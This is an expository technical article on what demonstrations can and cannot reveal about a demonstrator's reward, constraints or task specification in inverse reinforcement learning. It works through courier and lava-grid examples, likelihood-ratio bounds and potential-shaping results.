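# What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a task: the identifiability of rewards, rules and constraints

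## The problem of inferring a task from demonstrations

Learning a task from demonstrations means inferring an agent's objective from records of it carrying out the task. The agent is called the demonstrator, and a demonstration is one recorded sequence of the states it passed through and the actions it took. Engineers use this method when an objective is easier to show than to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the method in economics and machine learning, mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which nobody has a ready formula. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. However, different objectives can lead to the same actions. When they do, the demonstrations fit all of those objectives,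 and collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not help distinguish between them.

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) study an agent that moves about a grid of 64 tiles, including water, lava and recharging points. With probability 1 in 32, wind pushes the agent down a tile regardless of its action. From one or two demonstrations, their program recovered most of a rule about which tiles to visit and in what order. But if the task also forbade some kind of tile, such as lava, and the demonstration grid had none, the ban would not change how the agent moved, so nobody could learn it by watching. They add that when any two tasks have very similar policies in a given setting, an observer needs strong prior assumptions or side information (evidence other than demonstrations, such as an instruction) to tell them apart.

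### A courier, a lawn and an arcade

We can define the terms with a smaller example. A courier carries parcels from the gate of a campus to its depot. The courier's only choice is at the gate, between the lawn, which takes two moves (gate to lawn, lawn to depot), and the arcade, which takes three. The places are the states and the moves are the actions. The states, the actions and the probabilities of what each action leads to make up the *environment*, which does not include an objective. Every move on the campus succeeds, whereas wind disrupts a few of the moves on the grid.

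One way to write down the objective is as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. For example, the move into the depot might earn 10 and every other move 0. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the courier waits for it, and the courier tries to maximize the sum of the discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, at the gate, taking the lawn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking the arcade is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

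A *task specification* is the set of whole trajectories that count as doing the task, with no numerical rewards attached. "Reach the depot" is a specification, and so is "collect the post in the arcade, then reach the depot". The second depends on where the courier has already been, so a reward on the current state and action can capture it only if somebody knows in advance which part of the history matters and adds it to the state.

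A *constraint* is a condition the courier must never violate, whatever the reward, such as never riding on ice. The states it forbids form the unsafe set.

All of these describe what the courier is after. A *policy* describes what the courier does: it gives the probability of each action in each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of a reward function from a policy or from demonstrations. (Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a reward to a policy.)

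### Two models of the demonstrator

To infer an objective from actions, the observer must make an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions given that objective. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*, and two such models are standard.

Under optimal choice, the demonstrator always takes an action of the highest value. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the demonstrator keeps choosing optimally. Crossing the lawn is worth 9 to the courier and the arcade 8.1, so the courier crosses the lawn every time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour under this model does not vary smoothly with the reward. The courier would still always cross the lawn if its advantage shrank from 0.9 to 0.001, but would switch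 routes altogether if the advantage fell just below zero. The model also fits real people poorly, because they make different choices in what looks to the observer like the same situation, and even one trip through the arcade would contradict it.

Soft-optimal choice gives every action some probability and favours the better ones exponentially:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

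This is the softmax formula, where λ > 0 sets how random the policy is. The courier takes the lawn on 52 per cent of trips at λ = 10, on 71 per cent at λ = 1, and on all but about one trip in eight thousand at λ = 0.1. As λ goes to 0, the policy becomes optimal choice.

The values in the formula differ slightly from the ordinary ones. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, entropy being a measure of how unpredictable they are. This makes a state with several good options worth more than its best option alone:

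$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here r is the reward and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The courier has no choices left after the gate, so both calculations give the same two values there, 9 and 8.1.

Why should anybody behave like this? Machine-learning researchers usually argue from ignorance. Among all the policies that match what the observer knows, such as how often the demonstrator succeeds, they pick the one with the most entropy, because it assumes the least beyond those facts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take this line for task specifications, with a fixed bonus for any trajectory that counts as doing the task. (They also write λ for the size of that bonus, so in their notation a larger λ means a more reliable agent.)

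Econometricians derive the same formula from the opposite assumption, that the courier is strictly optimal but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee or a friend in the arcade. In 1987 John Rust added to the reward of each action a random shock that the decision maker observes and the researcher does not. If the shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, a particular bell-like curve, and are independent over time, the choice probabilities are given by the softmax. Rawat and Rust show that the values and the policy are the same as in the entropy version. But the entropy version treats the trips through the arcade as noise, while Rust's model assumes the courier had a good reason for each one.

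### When two objectives are indistinguishable

In a fixed environment, a behavioural model is a function F from objectives to behaviour. Two objectives A and B are *indistinguishable* when F(A) = F(B). An objective is *identifiable* within a class of candidates when no other candidate in the class produces the same behaviour. Often an objective is identifiable only up to a stated family of equivalents, such as rewards that differ by a constant, meaning that every candidate that produces the same behaviour belongs to that family. Rawat and Rust ask whether the map from preferences and beliefs to the policy can be inverted, and without further restrictions it cannot. The *feasible set* contains every candidate consistent with the data and the behavioural model. Cao and colleagues describe this set completely for the rewards of a soft-optimal demonstrator.

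The courier example shows that very different objectives can be indistinguishable from demonstrations. A second courier might have no interest in the depot and simply enjoy grass, with a reward of 0.9 for riding onto the lawn and 0 for everything else. At the gate, the lawn is worth 0.9 to this courier and the arcade 0. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two values, which is 0.9 for both couriers, so at λ = 1 both cross the lawn on 71 per cent of trips. Similarly, the observer cannot detect the ban on ice if all the recordings are from July, when there is no ice to avoid.

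Whether demonstrations can rule out a reward can depend on the assumed model of behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Under optimal choice, this reward predicts nothing because every action ties, so no observed policy can rule it out. Under soft-optimal choice, it predicts an even split at the gate, and a long run of trips with 71 per cent across the lawn rules it out. The mixture of choices carries information about how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another, which a demonstrator who never deviates does not supply. This gain depends on knowing λ, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the softmax unchanged.

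This problem is separate from having too few demonstrations. Suppose the observer has seen three trips, all across the lawn. A soft-optimal courier with λ = 1 produces such a run 36 per cent of the time, and a courier who tosses a coin at the gate produces it 12.5 per cent of the time, so three trips are only weak evidence of which courier the observer is watching. More trips would distinguish them. The estimator Cao and colleagues give divides the number of times the demonstrator takes each action in a state by the number of visits to that state. With endless observation, these fractions converge to the true policy if every state keeps recurring, which happens with a soft-optimal demonstrator as long as some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. On the campus, each new trip starts at the gate, and after a thousand trips the margin of error on the 71 per cent is about three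 percentage points.

That is an estimation problem, and solving it yields only the policy. Inferring the reward is a further problem, because an observer who knows the policy exactly still cannot tell whether the courier's goal is to deliver parcels or to be on the grass. More demonstrations in the same environment can help identify the reward only if the remaining candidates predict different behaviour there, so this is worth checking before paying for them.

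Trajectories from a strictly optimal demonstrator also don't show what it would do in states it never reaches. A courier who always crosses the lawn never enters the arcade, so even an endless record of trips would not include any choices the courier would make inside it. Anyone who claims that something is identifiable from unlimited data therefore has to specify whether the data are the whole policy or trajectories from a particular starting point.

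### Where the question comes from

Control theorists were the first to study this problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, looked for the criteria that lead to it and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked which costs make a given controller optimal in a linear control system, where the controller's response is proportional to the state of the system and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control effort. There is never just one such cost, because doubling a cost function does not change which controller is optimal.

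Economists had a related tradition of inferring preferences from choices, though AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions. Economists began studying sequences of decisions in the 1970s; Cao and colleagues cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of wages and the demand for labour. Rust's 1987 paper extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to choices over time, and the field that grew from it is called dynamic discrete choice.

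In machine learning, the usual starting points are Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), which observed that the problem has no unique answer, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The second paper characterised the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, called their abundance "degeneracy", and proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This rule selects a reward but adds no evidence that it is the true one. The econometricians Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) had independently found the same obstacle.

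### Copying behaviour and predicting it

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the objective. If the observer is building a delivery robot for the same campus in the same season, any of the indistinguishable objectives will do, because they all lead to the same policy.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being on grass or arriving at the depot. Their algorithm may never recover the weights, but its policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. Gammelli and colleagues set out the argument. Let μ(π) be the list of average discounted feature totals under a policy π, and w the list of weights. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance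 ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for any w of length at most 1.

Copying individual actions is less reliable, even in the same environment, because small errors lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must drive across a city quickly. A record of an expert's turns does not help at a junction the expert never reached, but a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs still applies there.

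A change in the environment can reveal the difference between the candidates. Suppose somebody fences off the far side of the lawn, so that a trip onto the grass ends there. With λ = 1, the courier who values the depot now takes the arcade on 99.97 per cent of trips, while the courier who enjoys grass still goes onto the lawn on 71 per cent. Similarly, if the lawn freezes in January, a courier bound by the ban on ice goes round it, but one without the ban may cross. An observer who settled on the wrong candidate in July will now make a bad forecast, even though that candidate fitted the July data perfectly. Rawat and Rust state more generally that two rewards that produce the same policy under one set of transition probabilities can produce different policies under another.

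Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a rule estimated before a reform is a poor guide to behaviour after it. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with Danish car taxes, which had been among the highest in the world for so long, and had varied so little, that past behaviour gave almost no basis for predicting the effects of a different tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast needs the right preferences, or at least assumptions strong enough to identify them, because other preferences can fit the old purchases but give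 a different forecast once the tax changes.

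## Calculating whether demonstrations can separate two tasks

An observer comparing two candidate tasks can calculate how far each demonstration should shift belief from one to the other, often before recording any. The behavioural model turns each task into a policy, and the environment turns each policy into a probability for every trajectory. A demonstration favours the task under which it is more probable.

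### Adding up the evidence

Call the tasks A and B. The observer starts with prior odds, the probability of B divided by the probability of A, which are 1 if the two seem equally likely. If the demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξₙ are independent of one another once the task is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the odds after seeing them:

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)}{P(A \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)} = \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(\xi_i \mid B)}{P(\xi_i \mid A)}$$

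The fraction inside the sum is the likelihood ratio of one demonstration. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, a rule that *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015) calls the factor principle. In Turing's invented example, two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. Each further independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so the logarithms of the ratios add.

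The probability of a trajectory is itself a product, with two factors for every step:

$$P(\xi \mid B) = \prod_t \pi_B(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The transition probabilities T are the same for both tasks, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the two policies at the states the demonstrator visited. The same terms cancel for a task specification, where the policies may depend on the whole trajectory so far. A gust of wind alone is therefore no evidence about the task, but it can carry the demonstrator to a state where the two tasks call for different actions. On the windy grid of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, for example, the agent slipped into water, then went out of its way to reach a drying tile before heading for a recharging point. This suggested a rule about drying off first, which a dry agent would have had no occasion to follow.

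If B is the true task, the average log likelihood ratio of a demonstration is

$$D(B \,\|\, A) = \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid B) \log\frac{P(\xi \mid B)}{P(\xi \mid A)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two trajectory distributions. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it for telling statistical populations apart, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* gives "information for discrimination" as one of its older names. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case every trajectory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and demonstrations never change the prior odds. Otherwise, n demonstrations of B raise the log odds by about n times the divergence, so the number needed to reach any given odds is roughly inversely proportional to the divergence.

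### Three places for the lava

Let task A be "reach the goal" and task B be "reach the goal and never cross lava". Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting, and every move succeeds. The demonstrator makes one choice, at the start, between two routes. It is soft-optimal at temperature λ = 1, so it picks a route with probability proportional to exp(−length). Under task B it applies the same rule to only the routes without lava. The observer starts from even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1.

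*Without lava*, the demonstrator has the same routes at the same costs under both tasks, so its policy is the same. The likelihood ratio is always 1, and the odds stay even however many demonstrations we see.

*Lava on the long route.* The clear route takes 4 steps and the lava route 10. Under A, the demonstrator takes the clear route with probability

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 0.9975$$

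and under B it does so with certainty. Each trip along the clear route thus favours B by a factor of 1 + e⁻⁶, or about 1.0025. Odds of 20 to 1 take ln 20 / ln(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 1,210 such trips.

A single lava crossing, on the other hand, refutes B, because its probability under B is zero. If A is true, the observer can expect a crossing about once in 404 demonstrations. Until then, each demonstration without a crossing slightly raises the odds in favour of B, even though A is true. A demonstrator with no ban has a 5 per cent chance of keeping off the lava for 1,210 trips, which would leave the observer with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a ban.

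*Lava on the short route.* The lava lies on the 4-step route, and a clear detour takes 6 steps. Under A, the demonstrator takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 12 per cent, and under B it always does. Each detour therefore favours B by a factor of 8.4, so two detours give odds of 70 to 1 in favour of B and three give about 590 to 1. If A is true, 88 per cent of trips cross the lava, so the first demonstration will probably refute B.

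Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the argument that covers all three environments. A ban removes the forbidden trajectories and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. If a demonstrator without the ban would break it with probability q, each demonstration that respects the ban favours it by 1/(1 − q). Here q is 0 with no lava, 0.0025 with lava on the long route and 0.88 with lava on the short one. A demonstration is informative about a ban only so far as obeying the ban changes the behaviour. (The formula is exact when every action has a certain outcome, and an approximation otherwise.)

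In Scobee and Sastry's test, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right under several constraints. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered some of these constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that hardly any agent heading right would make even without the ban. The algorithm adds a ban only if it reduces the divergence between predicted and observed trajectories by a set amount, which was 0.1 in this test. When every demonstration respects the ban, the reduction is log 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability that an unrestricted demonstrator would break the ban on a given trip. A threshold of 0.1 therefore excludes any ban that such a demonstrator would break on fewer than about one trip in ten. The algorithm would miss the ban on lava if the lava were on the long route, however many demonstrations the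 observer collected, because the reduction does not grow with their number. Scobee and Sastry accept such misses because lower thresholds let in more false constraints.

The value of q also depends on the rest of the task, which determines where an unrestricted demonstrator would go. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) used six demonstrations, one of them a failure, on a grid with lava. The true task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava and, after stepping in water, dry off before recharging. They scored each candidate task by the natural logarithm of its likelihood relative to an agent that moves at random. The full task scored 27, and the same task without the lava ban scored 15. The gap of 12 is a likelihood ratio of about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the ban, or a factor of roughly 7 per demonstration, not far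 from the 8.4 for the detour. Without the drying rule, however, adding the ban to "recharge" lowered the score from 5 to 4, so the same demonstrations counted slightly against the ban.

A likelihood ratio also compares only the two tasks it is given. Turing warned codebreakers that there could be "other theories not yet suggested". Suppose a third task, C, allows the demonstrator to cross lava but penalises each crossing as much as 10 extra steps. With lava on the short route, a demonstrator with task C takes the detour on 99.97 per cent of trips. The three detours that favour the ban over A by 590 to 1 favour it over C by a factor of only 1.001, and it would take about 8,900 detours to separate the ban from C at 20 to 1. The observer has good evidence that the demonstrator avoids the lava here, but almost none about whether it would cross if the detour were much longer.

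### How many demonstrations any test needs

No cleverer analysis of the same recordings gets round these numbers by much. As Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recall, comparing the likelihood ratio with a suitable threshold gives the lowest average error of any test. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved in 1978 that, for any test at all, the two error probabilities satisfy

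$$P(\text{choose } A \mid B) + P(\text{choose } B \mid A) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-n D(B \| A)}$$

*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) uses this to show that keeping both errors at or below δ requires n to be at least log(1/(4δ)) divided by the divergence. With lava on the long route the divergence is 0.0025, so keeping both errors to 5 per cent takes at least 650 demonstrations. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant from 0.5 to 0.69, which raises the minimum to about 780. The obvious test is to conclude that there is a ban unless somebody crosses the lava. This test is never wrong when the ban exists, and it needs about 1,210 demonstrations to reduce the other error to 5 per cent. The general bound is therefore within a factor of two of the number this simple test needs.

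The divergence is not symmetric. With lava on the long route, D(A‖B) is infinite because a demonstrator with task A sometimes crosses the lava, which B forbids. A single crossing rules out B, but the infinite average doesn't indicate how long the observer must wait to see one.

Pensia and colleagues show that this asymmetry matters most when one task starts out much less likely than the other. Their example compares a coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads with a small probability ε. The long lava route is the same problem with ε equal to 1/404. They count the samples needed to cut the chance of error to a tenth of what guessing would give. This number grows as log(1/α)/ε if "never" is the unlikely hypothesis, with prior probability α, but only as 1/ε, whatever α is, if "sometimes" is the unlikely one. An observer who initially gave the ban one chance in a thousand needs about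 4,000 trips without a crossing to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If the ban does not exist, about 930 trips give a 90 per cent chance of seeing a crossing, however certain of the ban the observer was at the start.

### A perfectly optimal demonstrator

An optimal demonstrator always takes the shortest route its task permits. With no lava, it still behaves identically under A and B. With lava on the long route, it takes the 4-step route under either task, so the divergence falls from 0.0025 to zero and the observer learns nothing. The demonstrator also never makes the occasional crossing that could have refuted the ban. With lava on the short route, a demonstrator with task A always crosses and one with task B always makes the detour, so a single demonstration identifies the task.

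Each lava-free demonstration multiplies the observer's odds in favour of the ban by 1 + exp(−6/λ) when the lava is on the long route and by 1 + exp(2/λ) when it is on the short one, where λ is the temperature. The table gives the number of these demonstrations needed to move the observer from even odds to 20 to 1.

| Environment | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | never | never | never | never |
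| Lava on the 10-step route, clear route of 4 | 62 | about 1,210 | about 488,000 | never |
| Lava on the 4-step route, clear route of 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A more erratic demonstrator is thus more informative when the lava is off the direct route and less informative when it is on it. Demonstrators who often wander down long routes but never down the one with lava are probably avoiding the lava, whereas those who rarely wander would be unlikely to take that route anyway.

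These figures also depend on the observer using the right λ. An observer who assumes λ = 2 when λ is actually 1 will calculate odds of 20 to 1 after 62 clear trips, but the correct odds are 1.17 to 1.

### Similar tasks and similar behaviour

The divergence makes precise how similar two policies are in a given environment, because it splits into a sum over states:

$$D(B \,\|\, A) = \sum_{s} N_B(s)\; D\big(\pi_B(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_A(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

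Here N_B(s) is the average number of visits to state s in one demonstration of B. Two policies that disagree completely in some state may still be almost impossible to separate if the demonstrator seldom reaches that state. In an extreme case from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, one kind of tile was effectively a dead end within the 15 steps that the agent planned ahead. The candidate rules they recovered differed from the true rule mainly in what should happen after that tile, and many of the resulting sequences had exactly the same score.

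The formula does not measure how similar two tasks sound. The wording of A and B stayed the same across the three lava environments, but the divergence was 0 in the first, 0.0025 in the second and 2.13 in the third. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia similarly note that the specification "avoid lava" picks out a different set of trajectories whenever the world changes.

Tasks that sound different can also call for the same behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then call for the same path in most mazes. They study training a program by reward, where the cheese is the true goal and the corner is a proxy for it. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also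 best for the true goal. If at most a share ε of the training mazes are distinguishing, a program that always heads for the corner can come within ε of the best possible score. Distinguishing mazes can be just as rare for someone observing demonstrations. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a hundred, an optimal mouse reveals its goal in the first such maze, but the observer has to watch a hundred mazes on average to see one.

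This definition is not quite what an observer needs, because it considers only whether the best behaviour for one goal would satisfy the other, and not the reverse. In a maze where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, every policy is equally good for the true goal, so the maze counts as non-distinguishing. Yet a mouse that wanders off there instead of going to the corner gives good evidence that it is not after the corner. The observer should also compare the trajectories that each goal would produce.

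The same calculation applies when the candidates are rewards and neither contains a ban. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal demonstrators whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For rewards that are close together, the divergence grows with the square of the difference in weights, so separating two rewards half as far apart takes about four times as many demonstrations. They prove that the squared error of their estimate from n demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the outcome of each action is certain and the model of the demonstrator is correct, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. These results hold for differences in weights that change the trajectory distribution. Some differences leave it unchanged, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these form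 a subspace that is the same whatever the true weights are. Along those directions the divergence is zero, and more demonstrations do not reduce the error.

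## Finding every reward that fits the behaviour

If the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly, finding every reward function that leads to this policy takes only algebra. An optimal demonstrator's policy gives a list of inequalities that the reward must satisfy, while a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy gives equations, which narrow the feasible set much further.

### Inequalities from an optimal demonstrator

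Ng and Russell worked out the inequalities in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows its policy. Each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, in any state, would lead somewhere better on average. If P_a is the matrix for taking action a everywhere, this means that P_πV is at least P_aV in every state, or

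$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The zero reward satisfies the inequalities whatever the demonstrator does, because setting R to zero makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also satisfies them, because each row of P_π and P_a sums to 1. Any positive multiple of a solution, or sum of two solutions, is also a solution.

For example, take two rooms, left and right, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator moves from the left room to the right one and then stays there for good. The right room is therefore worth 10R(right) and the left room R(left) + 9R(right). Each room gives one inequality, and both reduce to R(right) ≥ R(left). Half of all pairs (R(left), R(right)) satisfy this condition, including (0, 0) and (−5, 1000).

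The feasible set is larger still if the reward may depend on the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how to construct every reward in it. The value ψ(s) of each state can be any number. The reward for an action in state s must then equal ψ(s) minus the discounted average of ψ at the next state if the demonstrator takes that action, and can be anything lower than this if it doesn't. If the demonstrator takes only one action in each state, the rewards for its own actions can therefore be chosen freely, as long as the alternatives are made bad enough. A reward of −100 at every step fits the demonstrator's policy as well as a reward of +100, provided that every alternative is worse.

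One simple reward in this set gives 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other. Cao and colleagues suggest that the 1 could be replaced by any positive number in each state, but this can fail when the numbers differ between states. Suppose the demonstrator stays put in both rooms, and the reward for staying is 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. Staying on the left forever has a value of 1, while moving to the right room and staying there has a value of 9, so the observed policy is not optimal for this reward.

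The zero reward belongs in the set if the demonstrator may pick any of several tied actions. Skalse and Abate's exact result assumes instead that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action it never takes must then be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward unless the demonstrator takes every action in every state. Without this assumption, the observer cannot tell a worse action from an equally good one that the demonstrator never takes. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy then does not determine which other policies are optimal.

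### Equations from a soft-optimal demonstrator

The softmax formula says that a soft-optimal demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

The observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. The unknowns are the reward r and the value function V, and knowing either would give the other. Cao and colleagues proved that nothing in the policy restricts V. For every function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose value function is v:

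$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

We can check this by working forwards from the reward. If future states are worth v, then Q(s,a) is λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. The softmax of Q then returns π.

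The policy shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to. The choice of v determines that split.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state and leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a grid of 64 tiles with four moves from each, a reward has 256 numbers, the policy fixes 192 combinations of them, and 64 remain free. An optimal demonstrator's policy on the same grid would only impose inequalities, so it would fix none of the 256.

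### Potential shaping

Subtracting one fitting reward from another removes the policy term, which they share. If their value functions are v₁ and v₂, and Φ is v₁ − v₂, the rewards are related by

$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. The function Φ is called the potential. Along any trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added on arriving in a state cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only −Φ at the starting state remains, and no choice of action can affect it.

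The two couriers who each cross the lawn on 71 per cent of trips are an example of this. One earns 10 for reaching the depot, and the other earns 0.9 for riding onto the grass. Shaping turns the first reward into the second if the potential is 8.1 at the gate, 10 on the lawn, 9 at the arcade's entrance, 10 at its far end and 0 at the depot. Riding onto the lawn then gains 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.9, and the reward for the final move into the depot falls from 10 to 0. The rewards for all other moves stay the same.

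Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues point out that in a single environment, many other changes to the reward also leave an optimal demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, however, two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang (2026) restates the result in this form in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and traces it to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

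### Two rewards for a coin toss

If the demonstrator in the two-room example, with λ = 1, now tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move, each action has probability 0.5 and λ log π is −0.69 everywhere. The observer can choose any values for the two rooms. Choosing 0 for both makes the reward the same everywhere, while choosing 10 for the left room and 0 for the right makes it uneven.

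| Action | Flat reward, v = (0, 0) | Lopsided reward, v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | −0.69 | −0.69 − 9 + 10 = 0.31 |
| Move from left to right | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0 + 10 = 9.31 |
| Stay in the right room | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0 + 0 = −0.69 |
| Move from right to left | −0.69 | −0.69 − 9 + 0 = −9.69 |

A soft-optimal demonstrator with the lopsided reward also stays or moves with equal probability, although the reward alone might suggest that it loves going right and hates going back. In the left room, moving earns 9.31 and leads to a room worth 0, while staying earns 0.31 and keeps the demonstrator in a room worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting, so both actions total 9.31. In the right room, staying earns −0.69 and keeps the demonstrator in the room worth 0, while moving earns −9.69 and leads to the room worth 9 after discounting, so both total −0.69. Because the actions tie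 in each room, the softmax gives each a probability of one half.

The values of 10 and 0 were arbitrary. If they were 1,000 and 0, moving right would earn about 999, and the demonstrator would still choose between the two actions with equal probability. A single entry in an inferred reward table is therefore no evidence of what the demonstrator likes, unless the observer has some other reason to trust the value function used to calculate it.

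### Why mistakes reveal the ranking of policies

Although the individual rewards are so uncertain, some facts hold across the whole feasible set. Under the lopsided reward, staying in the left room forever earns 0.31 a step, a discounted total of 3.07. Moving at every step alternates between gaining 9.31 and losing 9.69, which also gives a discounted total of 3.07, as does every other policy that starts on the left. Under the flat reward, every policy's total is −6.93. The totals differ between the two rewards, but all policies are equally good under each.

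Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general for noisy demonstrators. They compare optimal choice with two noisy models: soft-optimal choice, which they call maximal causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal values. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes but values each action as if it would make none later, so it does not value a state more highly for having several good options.

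They also let the reward depend on the state an action leads to, which allows another change that behaviour cannot reveal. If moving leads to either room with equal chance, it can pay 2 whichever room comes up, or 4 in one and 0 in the other. Only the average matters to the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate call such a change *S′-redistribution*. Their theorems give the exact ambiguity for each model:

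| Behavioural model | What the policy leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
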